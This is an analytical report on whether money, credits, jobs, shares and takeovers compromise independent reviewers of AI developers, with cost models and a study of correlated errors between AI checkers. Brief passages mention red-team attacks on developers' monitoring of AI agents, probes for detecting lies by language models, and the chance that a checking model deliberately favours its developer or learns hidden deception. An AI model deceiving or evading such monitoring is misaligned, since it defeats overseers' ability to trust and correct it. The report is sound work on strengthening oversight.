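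Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Commenters replied that a developer could still gain an advantage by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the design choices that raised the score. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Nobody outside the company could check the claimed score at the time. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed it was legitimate but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

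Later data allow a partial test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its performance on problems whose solutions Epoch had held back.

| Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

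The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI lacked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

Nobody has shown that access raised OpenAI's scores, but these data can't rule it out. For Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 25 percentage points, so the advantage could be large. OpenAI also had the text of every problem in those tiers, so the comparison tests only whether seeing the solutions helped. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. Running a competitor's model on both groups would help check this, because its developer had seen neither.

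Epoch's corrections to the benchmark offer another possible test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. A model that gave the same wrong answer as the original answer key may have learned it from the key, or may have made the same mistake as the problem's author, so competitors' models would again be needed for comparison.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's funding did not make Epoch score its models leniently. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI claimed o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch's own test gave 11%. Epoch published its lower figure and suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. The released version of o3 also scored lower in Epoch's testing than OpenAI had claimed. BusinessGhana reports that Epoch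 had used a different set of problems, and that the released model was not the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. The lower scores therefore don't show that OpenAI cheated, but Epoch was evidently willing to publish results that were unfavorable to its funder.

The payment did affect what Epoch AI disclosed and who could see the problems. Epoch now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and its benchmark page names OpenAI as the funder. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells access on uniform terms to the programs that check solutions and gives no company exclusive access. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

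### How far the evidence applies to AI reviewers

AI reviewers face much of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, since many want developers to invite them back, just as the auditors wanted plants to rehire them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the main proposals for independent verification organizations, developers would typically select and pay the organization that certifies them. Gujarat's old system worked the same way. The pressure could be greater in AI because reviewers have few possible clients.

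AI reviewers also work to less precise standards. Gujarat's auditors misreported quantities that an engineer with the same equipment could remeasure a few days later. When a reviewer judges that a model poses "very low" risk, there is often no comparable number to check. A reviewer under pressure can choose a milder adjective, and repeating the tests would not reveal this.

Nonprofit status and public reputation may offer some protection. Gujarat's auditors were private firms that sent reports to a regulator that barely reviewed them. METR is a nonprofit that publishes under its own name for readers who can often spot a weak argument, so it would probably lose more from being caught hiding problems than it could gain from pleasing one company. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy let auditors charge more even in Gujarat, but they doubt that reputation is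 enough without regulatory oversight. S&P had a reputation to protect in 1974 and still raised its ratings, and Epoch, a nonprofit, agreed to keep its sponsor's name secret.

Fabrication is therefore likely to be much rarer among today's AI reviewers than it was in Gujarat, and the 29% figure shouldn't be applied to them. Careful wording, narrow questions and restrictive contracts seem more likely. A commercial market of verifiers competing on price would be more like Gujarat's.

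### An experiment on AI reviewers

There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI reviewers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who pays for evaluations but doesn't test whether the money changes their findings.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could plant ten flaws in an AI-generated safety paper and give it to many review teams, along with its data and code. One flaw might be a failed run missing from the results, and another a conclusion stronger than the data support. Every team would receive the same fee, but a coin toss would decide whether a developer or an independent fund paid it. A second coin toss would decide whether the developer or a lottery chose who got the next paid review. This would separate the effect of payment from the effect of selection, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. The researchers would count the flaws each team reported, and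 graders who didn't know who had paid would rate how serious each report made the flaws sound.

The required number of reviews depends on how much teams differ in skill. Suppose the share of flaws they report has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. They would need

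$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2(2.8)^2(0.2)^2}{(0.1)^2}\approx 63$$

reviews with each source of payment, or 126 in all. The same 126 reviews would also measure the effect of selection, although finding out whether the two effects reinforce each other would take a larger sample. At $10,000 per review, the fees would come to about $1.3 million, less than 2% of the commitments METR raised in six months.

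The threat of losing future work would be credible only if a real developer took part and chose some of the reviewers. Fewer than 126 organizations do this work, so most teams would consist of a few researchers hired for the study. A $10,000 fee is a much smaller temptation than a contract that pays a reviewer's staff for years, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of payment.

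## Free tokens, credits and compute from developers

Several reviewers, including METR and AVERI, refuse cash from developers but accept help in kind, usually free tokens or API credits. A developer can also raise a reviewer's rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send per minute or other period), switch off a model's safeguards for a test, or run the reviewer's software on its own machines.

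Reviewers rarely publish what this help is worth, but METR (2026) put a value on usage stolen from its account. In March 2026, an attacker took an access key from a web application that a METR researcher had accidentally left unprotected, and used AI models on METR's account for three weeks. METR estimates that this usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not provided the credits for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so many tokens. It also had no bill to watch and no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR used about $400,000 in credits on the Hugging Face investigation. Neither figure shows how much METR uses in a year, but both are large compared with the budget of a small nonprofit.

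Most researchers get far less. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) sets the usual award at $1,000 in API credits, for safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority. OpenAI also offers up to $1,000. Both programmes cover only publicly available models. OpenAI also plans to give 100,000 scientists from all fields free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). A chat subscription is of limited use for running thousands of automated tests, but some academics who review OpenAI's claims may soon use free access from OpenAI to help with their reading.

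### A budget the developer can shrink

A grant of credits is less secure than the same amount in cash. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated in January 2026, credits normally expire after a year, and OpenAI can suspend a customer's credits when it suspends their use of the service. It can also change the terms at any time. OpenAI does not extend or renew its research grants, so a researcher whose project runs past the expiry date loses any unused credits.

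Anthropic can reject an application without giving a reason, and it holds successful applicants to its ordinary usage policy. That policy can hinder safety research, because testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests means sending it some, and Anthropic takes enforcement action if too many of a researcher's prompts break the policy. It can grant exemptions, but the route it describes is for people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee, and that employee must start the approval process. Researchers without such a contact may therefore be unable to run some tests. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to a separate bug bounty programme.

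The terms of free credits can change, as they did in Anthropic's programme for scientists. In May 2025, UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) advertised awards of up to $20,000. Under the rules of August 2026, Anthropic decides the amount at its sole discretion and can cancel the programme. The rules also let Anthropic use recipients' names and photographs in advertising. The programme is not meant for safety reviewers, but they should refuse any similar clause, because it would let a developer advertise with the name of someone who is supposed to check its work.

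These are standard terms, and a large reviewer such as METR may have negotiated better ones. There also seems to be no public case of a developer cutting a safety reviewer's credits because of a finding. But a Hacker News user, ofirpress, wrote that developers usually agree to give free credits only once a benchmark is "pretty popular". If this one person's account is typical, a reviewer has to find money to run a test that isn't well known.

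### Credits that work on one company's models

Customers cannot transfer OpenAI's credits, which work only on the service OpenAI issued them for. Anthropic's research credits pay only for Claude. Suppose a reviewer has $20,000 in Anthropic credits and no cash for software. If it wants an AI model's help checking a paper that Claude wrote, it will probably use Claude, even though another model might be less likely to share Claude's errors.

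Companies know that free credits influence what people use. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives startups credits they can spend on AI models. Mezha.Media reports that Howard Wright, who ran its startup programme, said he hoped startups would "continue to choose AWS as their first stop" in exchange. This example is about startups, and nobody seems to have measured whether credits change which models reviewers use. But reviewers build up prompts, scripts and experience around the model they use most, so switching gets harder over time.

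AVERI reduces this problem by taking credits from six companies, so in principle it could use one company's model to check another's research. That would not be entirely neutral either, since the companies may be competitors and the one supplying the credits might welcome a harsh review.

### Experiments the supplier can see

Applicants to Anthropic's programme must describe their team and research topic, so the company learns what they plan to study before they begin. Once testing starts, the developer can also count the requests. Evaluators who test a model through its owner's API send the owner their prompts in plain text, as MINT Research explains in its account of AVERI's pilot with Google. This raises the same worry as OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems.

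The developer could also recognize the reviewer's account. In the Hacker News thread, another user asked whether developers would know to treat requests from a benchmark maker's key "with care". A reply said that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs "mystery shopper" checks as well as using its own keys. A reviewer can do the same by buying ordinary access under a name the developer doesn't know and repeating a sample of its tests. Repeating a hundred prompts might cost only a few dollars. This won't work for an unreleased model, which only invited reviewers can use.

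Some developers offer zero data retention, meaning that they do not store prompts and answers, but the reviewer still sends readable text and has to trust the promise. AVERI's pilot used a stronger method, sending encrypted questions to Google's model inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer designed so that even its owner cannot read what is being processed there. According to MINT Research, the extra computation was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The enclave hid the questions quite well, but AVERI still depended on Google's cooperation and on a machine that Google owned. Google's services also signed the report confirming that the enclave was genuine, and the parties could not inspect all of the code.

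### What more credits can buy

Credits let a reviewer run more queries on a model, but they don't give access to its internals. How much this matters depends on the audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how far one resource can replace another.

Their procedure has seven steps. The researcher

1. chooses something to audit;
2. chooses a measure of success;
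3. designs a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor;
4. lists the resources the auditor might have;
5. trains the probe with every combination of those resources;
6. repeats this with different probe designs and keeps the best score for each combination;
7. draws curves connecting the combinations that score equally well.

An auditor can trade queries for access if a curve connects a combination with many queries and little access to one with few queries and more access. The procedure works only in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the right answers and controls every resource.

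Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access, from the model's final output to its internal layers; data, meaning the number of queries; and compute, meaning the size of the probe.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. Asking more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see.

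The manipulation task was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. Success in this task and the third is the chance that the probe gives a random bad case a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With access to only the final prediction, the probe's success rate stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers added roughly another 0.11 in total.

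The last task was detecting lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the lie detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking one internal layer, except with Mistral's model, where more transcripts could replace the internal layers. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035.

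A developer that offers generous credits but refuses access to internal layers could therefore give a fairness auditor nearly everything it needs, but give very little to an auditor who suspects manipulation. A reviewer should work out which kind of audit it is doing before accepting more credits in place of access.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to other audits. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and more data sometimes made them worse. The finding about compute is also limited, because the largest lie-detection probe had about 30,000 parameters per layer of access, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. The study therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can manage with a small budget for running AI agents.

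### What reviewing 100 reports might cost

Suppose a small reviewer wants to check 100 experiment reports that a developer's AI system wrote. Every number below is an assumption:

- The reviewer spends $800,000 a year in cash.
- The model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These were Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the current price of whichever model the reviewer uses should replace them.
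- An AI agent checks each report five times, looking for a different kind of error each time. Each pass uses 1 million input tokens, because the agent rereads the code and logs as it works, and 40,000 output tokens.
- The reviewer reruns 20 experiments, chosen at random, three times each. The experiments test the developer's own model, and each run uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens.
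- There are no discounts, and staff time is extra.

| Work | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 reading passes | 500 million | 20 million | $3,000 |
| 60 experiment runs | 6 billion | 600 million | $45,000 |
| Total | 6.5 billion | 620 million | $48,000 |

The bill is 6% of the reviewer's annual budget, and a standard $1,000 research grant would cover about 2% of the bill. The cost depends most on the size of the experiments. If each run used ten times as many tokens, the total would be $453,000, or 57% of the budget. Experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, which train a small open-weight model for half an hour, would cost much less to rerun and would not need the developer's model.

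Now suppose the credits end when the reviewer has used half of them. It has spent $3,000 reading all 100 reports and $21,000 on 28 runs, enough to complete nine of the 20 experiments and one run of a tenth. If 10 of the 100 reports contain a false result that a rerun would always expose, the chance of catching at least one by rerunning falls from about 90% to 63%. The reviewer could still publish, but finding no false results would be much weaker evidence that there are none.

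The reviewer could pay cash for the analysis, which would take about 0.4% of its budget. It could then choose any model for that work and use credits only to run the developer's model, which has no substitute.

### Accepting credits safely

The best argument for credits is that nobody can test a model without running it. If reviewers paid list price, $48,000 of donors' money in this example would go to the company under review. Reviewers who paid would still be sending the company prompts it can read, and would still have to follow its usage policy. Credits also can't pay salaries, so they are less tempting than a fee of the same size. Publicly funded computers could replace some of this help, but they can't run a closed model unless its developer agrees.

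There is still a case against working only for credits. Credits cover computing but not staff, so a nonprofit that tests a developer's model for credits alone may be using donors' money to do work that the developer would otherwise have bought. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors".

Accepting credits to run the model under test seems reasonable, provided the reviewer gets the full amount in advance. The developer should promise in writing not to withdraw or reduce the credits, and they should expire well after the planned end of the review. A fixed amount also limits the damage if someone steals the reviewer's API key. The grant should not restrict the findings, the choice of tests or the use of competitors' models, or give the developer the right to use the reviewer's name in advertising.

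The reviewer should then publish what it used, valued at list price, and what share of its total resources that was. If the developer covers the whole $48,000 and the reviewer also spends its $800,000 in cash, credits make up 5.7% of the total. If the reviewer instead used $400,000 in credits, as METR did on the Hugging Face investigation, they would make up a third of the total.

Finally, the reviewer needs a reserve to finish the work. In the example, $24,000, or 3% of the annual budget, would cover the second half of the review. A small reviewer could not set aside $200,000 to finish a $400,000 investigation, so it would have to rely on the written promise. It should also run its experiments in random order, so that if the credits end early, the finished experiments are still a fair sample of those planned.

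## Jobs, shares and takeovers

A reviewer may accept no cash or credits from a developer, but its staff may still want to work for one. METR explained in *FYI* that it deliberately hires from the same small group of specialists that developers hire from, because the safety arguments it checks increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models.

METR seems able to compete with developers on salary. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and a job-board copy of *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000. But developers can also pay in shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have. If a developer's value rises after someone joins, their shares could easily be worth more than their salary.

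The prospect of a job with a developer can influence a reviewer even if the developer never offers one. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October it published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Such reviewers spend weeks with people who might later interview them for a job. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so the arrangement doesn't rule out criticism. A developer may even prefer to hire someone who finds serious flaws, in which case wanting a job there would make a reviewer more thorough. A developer seems more likely to reward a reviewer for finding a bug it wants to fix than for publicly judging its model too dangerous to release.

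METR has raised a related concern about Anthropic's own staff. In the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the least worrying answer on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warned that people might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, although the reviewers had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The reviewers also discussed the evidence with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. They didn't work for Anthropic, but any who hoped to would have felt a milder form of the same pressure.

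A job offer can be a larger conflict of interest than shares, though shares are the more obvious one. Suppose a reviewer holds $500,000 of a developer's shares and a harsh report would lower their value by 1%, a loss of $5,000. Another reviewer has an offer from the same developer that pays $300,000 a year more than reviewing. If a harsh report creates a 5% chance that the developer withdraws the offer, the expected loss in the first year is $15,000. These figures are invented, but one report is unlikely to change the value of a very large company much, whereas it could end a reviewer's chances of working there.

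### Who has moved

Several people who lead or oversee review bodies came from developers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where her work included evaluating advanced models, according to AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Brundage at AVERI and Kokotajlo, who is on Apollo's board, also came from OpenAI.

Former employees of a developer know which records it keeps and which questions its staff would find awkward, but they can also have continuing obligations to it. Barnes wrote in a forum comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares "to minimize real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work. She also disclosed that, on leaving OpenAI, she had signed a secret agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Her more recent legal advice was that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Selling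 shares doesn't end such a promise, so a reviewer should ask new staff about old contracts as well as investments.

Moves from reviewers to developers are harder to document, and nobody seems to have published a count. One well-documented departure from METR was to another outside body, the AI Underwriting Company, where Rajiv Dattani was working by January 2026. An old METR staff page, *Rajiv Dattani*, lists him as chief operating officer in charge of METR's partnerships with developers. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes a move to a developer from a funder, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The essay's author did research there, but a grantmaker planning the same kind of move could affect which reviewers get money.

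These cases show that people move within a small field, but not that anyone softened a finding to get a job. Some former employees are among the developers' harsher critics. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare reports by people who later joined the company they had reviewed with reports by colleagues who didn't. This comparison would be very weak for now because there are so few reviewers and each works on different questions.

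### What the reviewers' rules cover

METR's summary of its conflict-of-interest policy says it will mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. The summary links to a full policy but does not define a conflict, set a limit on shares or explain when a close relationship requires someone to step aside.

METR's policy requires disclosure only of "unmitigated" conflicts, so if METR removes a shareholder from a team, it can reasonably regard the conflict as mitigated and leave it out of the report. A reader who finds no disclosure then can't tell whether the team had no ties or METR had dealt with some. The Anthropic review described above identifies its reviewers only as "a small team within METR" and doesn't mention their shares, relationships or job talks. Under METR's policy, that should mean no unmitigated conflict remained. METR could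 easily add a sentence confirming this.

Apollo Research has a more specific rule. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organization from evaluating that organization. A signed job offer would presumably count as a financial interest, but a close friendship probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether a spouse's shares or an informal conversation about a job would.

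Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. This appears stricter than METR's commitment because it would include ties the reviewer thinks it has already handled. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Neither METR's summary nor Apollo's published rules include a cooling-off period. Recusal for financial interests would not cover a researcher who left a developer last month and sold every share, but who may now have to judge a safety system that close friends built.

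### Remedies in a small field

A reviewer can fairly easily apply a cooling-off period to people it hires from a developer, for example by having them work only on other companies for a year. The drawback is that knowledge of how a developer trains its models goes out of date quickly, so some of the most useful knowledge will be outdated by the time they can use it.

Restricting people after they leave is much harder. A ban on joining any company they had recently reviewed would have barred the staff who worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from four of the largest employers in the field. Some researchers would refuse to work for METR on those terms. Courts might not enforce the ban either, because METR hires in Berkeley and California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

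Financial auditing avoids part of this problem by restricting the audit firm. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A broad version of this rule would be risky in AI because a developer could get rid of a tough reviewer by hiring one of its staff. It would be safer to require another reviewer to recheck the departing person's recent work at the developer's expense.

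For a single review, a ban on discussing jobs with the developer seems less burdensome by comparison. METR began its review of Anthropic's February risk report on March 6, 2026 and published it on May 8, so the ban would have lasted nine weeks. But METR published at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and monitoring between late October 2025 and early November 2026. Someone who worked on all of them would hardly ever be free to talk to Anthropic about a job. METR could rotate its staff between companies, though having fewer than 50 employees limits how much it can do this. It could also let people start job talks whenever they like, provided they tell a manager first and leave the review that day.

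Selling shares is the cleanest way for a reviewer to remove a financial interest in a developer, but holders of private shares often have to wait for a sale that the company organizes or permits. The developer might therefore decide when a reviewer can become independent of it. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without telling the owner what it does with them, doesn't help much here. If the trust starts with shares in one private company and the trustee can't sell them, the owner still knows what it holds. Reviewers also need a sensible threshold for which holdings count as a conflict, because anyone with an ordinary index fund has some money in the AI industry.

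Higher pay makes reviewers less tempted to leave and doesn't restrict anyone. If METR had 50 employees earning the midpoint of its advertised range, about $395,000, salaries would cost nearly $20 million a year. The $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026 would cover that for about three and a half years, with nothing left for benefits or other costs. Even then, METR would match only the salaries that developers pay, not the shares they give employees.

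### Recusal in a team of six

Suppose a developer's AI agents write a paper claiming that a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Six people spend eight weeks reviewing it, and two of them have ties to the developer.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can judge | Tie to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training methods, model internals | Former employee with shares |
| B | Training methods, evaluation design | Job offer |
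| C | Evaluation design, statistics | None |
| D | Statistics, code | None |
| E | Code, security | None |
| F | Security, governance | None |

If A and B step aside, the team loses a third of its members and everyone who understands training methods or model internals. The other four can rerun the code and confirm the numbers, but they can't judge whether the method made the model more honest or taught it to deceive in ways the benchmark misses, which is probably the most important question about the paper.

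If conflicts were random, removing two people from a team of six would remove both of its experts on training only about 7% of the time (one of 15 possible pairs). But the people a team most needs are the most likely to have a conflict. People often learn how a developer trains its models by working there, and they may leave with shares. Developers also make job offers to people whose skills they need.

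Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise. Hiring two specialists for eight weeks at the top of METR's advertised range would cost about $155,000 in salary, if the team could find two without ties of their own.

A cheaper arrangement would treat A as a witness. The other four would send A written factual questions about the developer's training, and A would have no say in how serious the findings were. Some risk would remain, because nobody else on the team could easily tell if A's answers were slanted. B could choose between the offer and the review. If B turned the offer down and agreed not to reopen talks until six months after publication, the team would regain its knowledge of training and would need to hire only a specialist in model internals.

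If the team can't replace A and B, it should disclose their ties and have an outsider recheck whatever they judged harmless. Their criticisms need less rechecking, since their interests give them a reason to be lenient. Recusal isn't possible in the smallest reviews. When METR sent one person to test Anthropic's monitoring, a conflict would have meant sending someone else or cancelling the exercise.

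### When a developer buys the reviewer

A for-profit reviewer can offer its staff shares, which helps it compete with developers for employees. Staff who hold shares, like the founders and investors, then have a reason to hope that someone buys the company. A developer that wants the reviewer's skills is an obvious buyer, so the whole organization can have the same conflict of interest as an employee hoping for a job offer from a developer.

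On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which helps businesses find security weaknesses in AI systems they are developing. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers", once the deal was final. Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million from investors, most of it the previous July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Promptfoo mainly supplied testing tools rather than publishing reviews of OpenAI, but a business that uses those tools to check an OpenAI agent on Frontier will be relying on the agent's maker for the test.

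Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. At that price, a person with 1% of the company would have received over $50 million, far more than any salary or fee discussed so far. Goodfire is also one of the four reviewers that OpenAI signed up in November 2026, and the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay separate. Its owners may still expect a higher offer from OpenAI or a competitor, and a hostile assessment could make one less likely.

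Some reviewers' published rules would hinder a takeover. SecureBio does not let any AI developer have organizational or financial control over its research or assessments, so a purchase would almost certainly violate its rules. Apollo Research refuses investments from organizations it evaluates, which prevents a developer under review from buying a small stake, but the rule doesn't explicitly address a sale of the entire company. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to sell, but a developer could still hire much of its staff, and it would lose at least a fifth of its workforce if ten people left.

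A review contract could include a standstill, under which the developer promises not to offer to buy the reviewer during the review or for a year afterwards. The reviewer's investors would dislike this because it removes a likely buyer. Other developers might still insist on protection, since a reviewer often holds confidential material from several of them and a purchase could give one company's secrets to a competitor. They could require the reviewer to return or destroy their material before any change of ownership, and to tell them as soon as takeover talks with a competitor begin.

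## Checking a developer's AI-generated research with the developer's own models

A reviewer can turn down a company's money, shares and job offers and still use the company's model to check its research. Reviewers often have good reasons to do this. The developer's credits may work only on its own models, its model may be the best available, and 1,601 automated methods are too many for people to read themselves. But if Claude both wrote the research and checks it, it may miss some errors both times.

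Checking a developer's AI-generated research with the developer's own models can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies. The model checking the research may have the same knowledge gap as the model that wrote it and miss the same flaw, so their errors are correlated. It may also overrate work from its own model family, a bias called self-preference. Even if the model is a good and fair judge, the developer can change it, restrict what it answers or see what the reviewer asks. Using another company's model should help with correlated errors and self-preference, but that company would then control the model instead of the reviewer. A model could also favor its developer deliberately, and the experiments described here couldn't distinguish this from an unintentional error.

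### How many flaws two checkers miss

Suppose two checkers read the same paper and each misses a share $p$ of its flaws. For any one flaw, let $X$ be 1 if checker A misses it and 0 if A catches it, and let $Y$ be the same for checker B. Both variables have mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{E[XY]-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The term $E[XY]$ is the probability that both checkers miss the flaw. Rearranging gives

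$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+r\,p(1-p).$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of flaws and their errors are uncorrelated ($r=0$), 4% of flaws get past both. If $r=0.6$, that share rises to $0.04+0.6\times0.16=0.136$, or 13.6%. Out of 100 flaws, adding the second checker cuts the number missed from 20 to 4 in the first case, but only to about 14 in the second.

Checkers with different miss rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ need a slightly longer formula:

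$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Ap_B+r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

A weaker model can be the better second checker if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. Suppose checker A misses 20% of flaws. If the second checker is a model from the same family that also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is $r=0.6$, the two together miss 13.6%. If the second checker is another company's model that misses 40%, with $r=0.2$, they miss 11.9%. At that correlation, the outside model could miss up to about 48% of flaws before the same-family model became the better choice.

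Both $p$ and $r$ are averages, though. Two models might make unrelated errors in arithmetic but fail together on a statistical method that neither handles well. A reviewer therefore needs figures for the kind of flaw that would matter most in the paper.

### How alike models' errors are

In practice, nobody knows $r$ for a given pair of models and a given kind of paper, but several studies offer clues. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similarly two models answer, which they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. CAPA corrects for this:

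$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that lean slightly in opposite directions still count as similar. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are right as often as these two and choose evenly among the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would produce, and the maximum is 1.

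Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 65% of questions, if their answers were unrelated. If they agree on 80% instead, their CAPA is about 0.42.

CAPA extends an older measure, error consistency, which depends only on whether each model was right or wrong. When two checkers have the same miss rate, error consistency equals the $r$ in the joint-miss formula. CAPA usually gives a somewhat different number because it also depends on whether the models gave the same wrong answer.

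Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a similar result from Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, choosing at random among the three wrong ones would give 33%. The 60% describes which wrong answers the models chose once both had failed, not how often they failed together, so it isn't a value of $r$.

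These results come largely from multiple-choice tests. A model reviewing a paper has no list of options and has to find problems nobody has pointed out, so its errors might be more or less similar to another model's than these tests suggest.

### Adding a model from another company

Song's own experiment comes closer to a reviewer's job. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them. In the main comparison, Claude worked in a fresh session, and both Claude and GPT-5.4 saw only the finished work, not the request behind it.

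| Two reviews by | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's lead of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed, and its lead was only 4.1 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it differed from Claude or simply because it was better at finding errors.

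Luck also had some effect, because the main comparison used the best of Claude's three rounds of reviews, which caught 56 errors, while the other two caught 37 and 29. But even the worst combination of a Claude round and a GPT-5.4 round caught 44.7% of the errors, more than the best combination of two Claude rounds.

In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 in common. The longer formula gives an $r$ of about 0.31, so the two models' misses were clearly related but far from identical.

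An outside model can also be worse at some jobs. Song gave each reviewer a score that combined how many errors it found with how many of its alarms were right. Claude scored highest on code, while all the outside reviewers beat all the Claude reviewers on tutorials. The cheapest Gemini model did no better overall than Claude. Outside models also raised some false alarms because they lacked information about Claude's tools. Of their 1,995 false positives, 136 wrongly flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. Song didn't test the differences between types of work for statistical significance, so they are only weak evidence that a reviewer should use the developer's model for code and another company's for the written argument.

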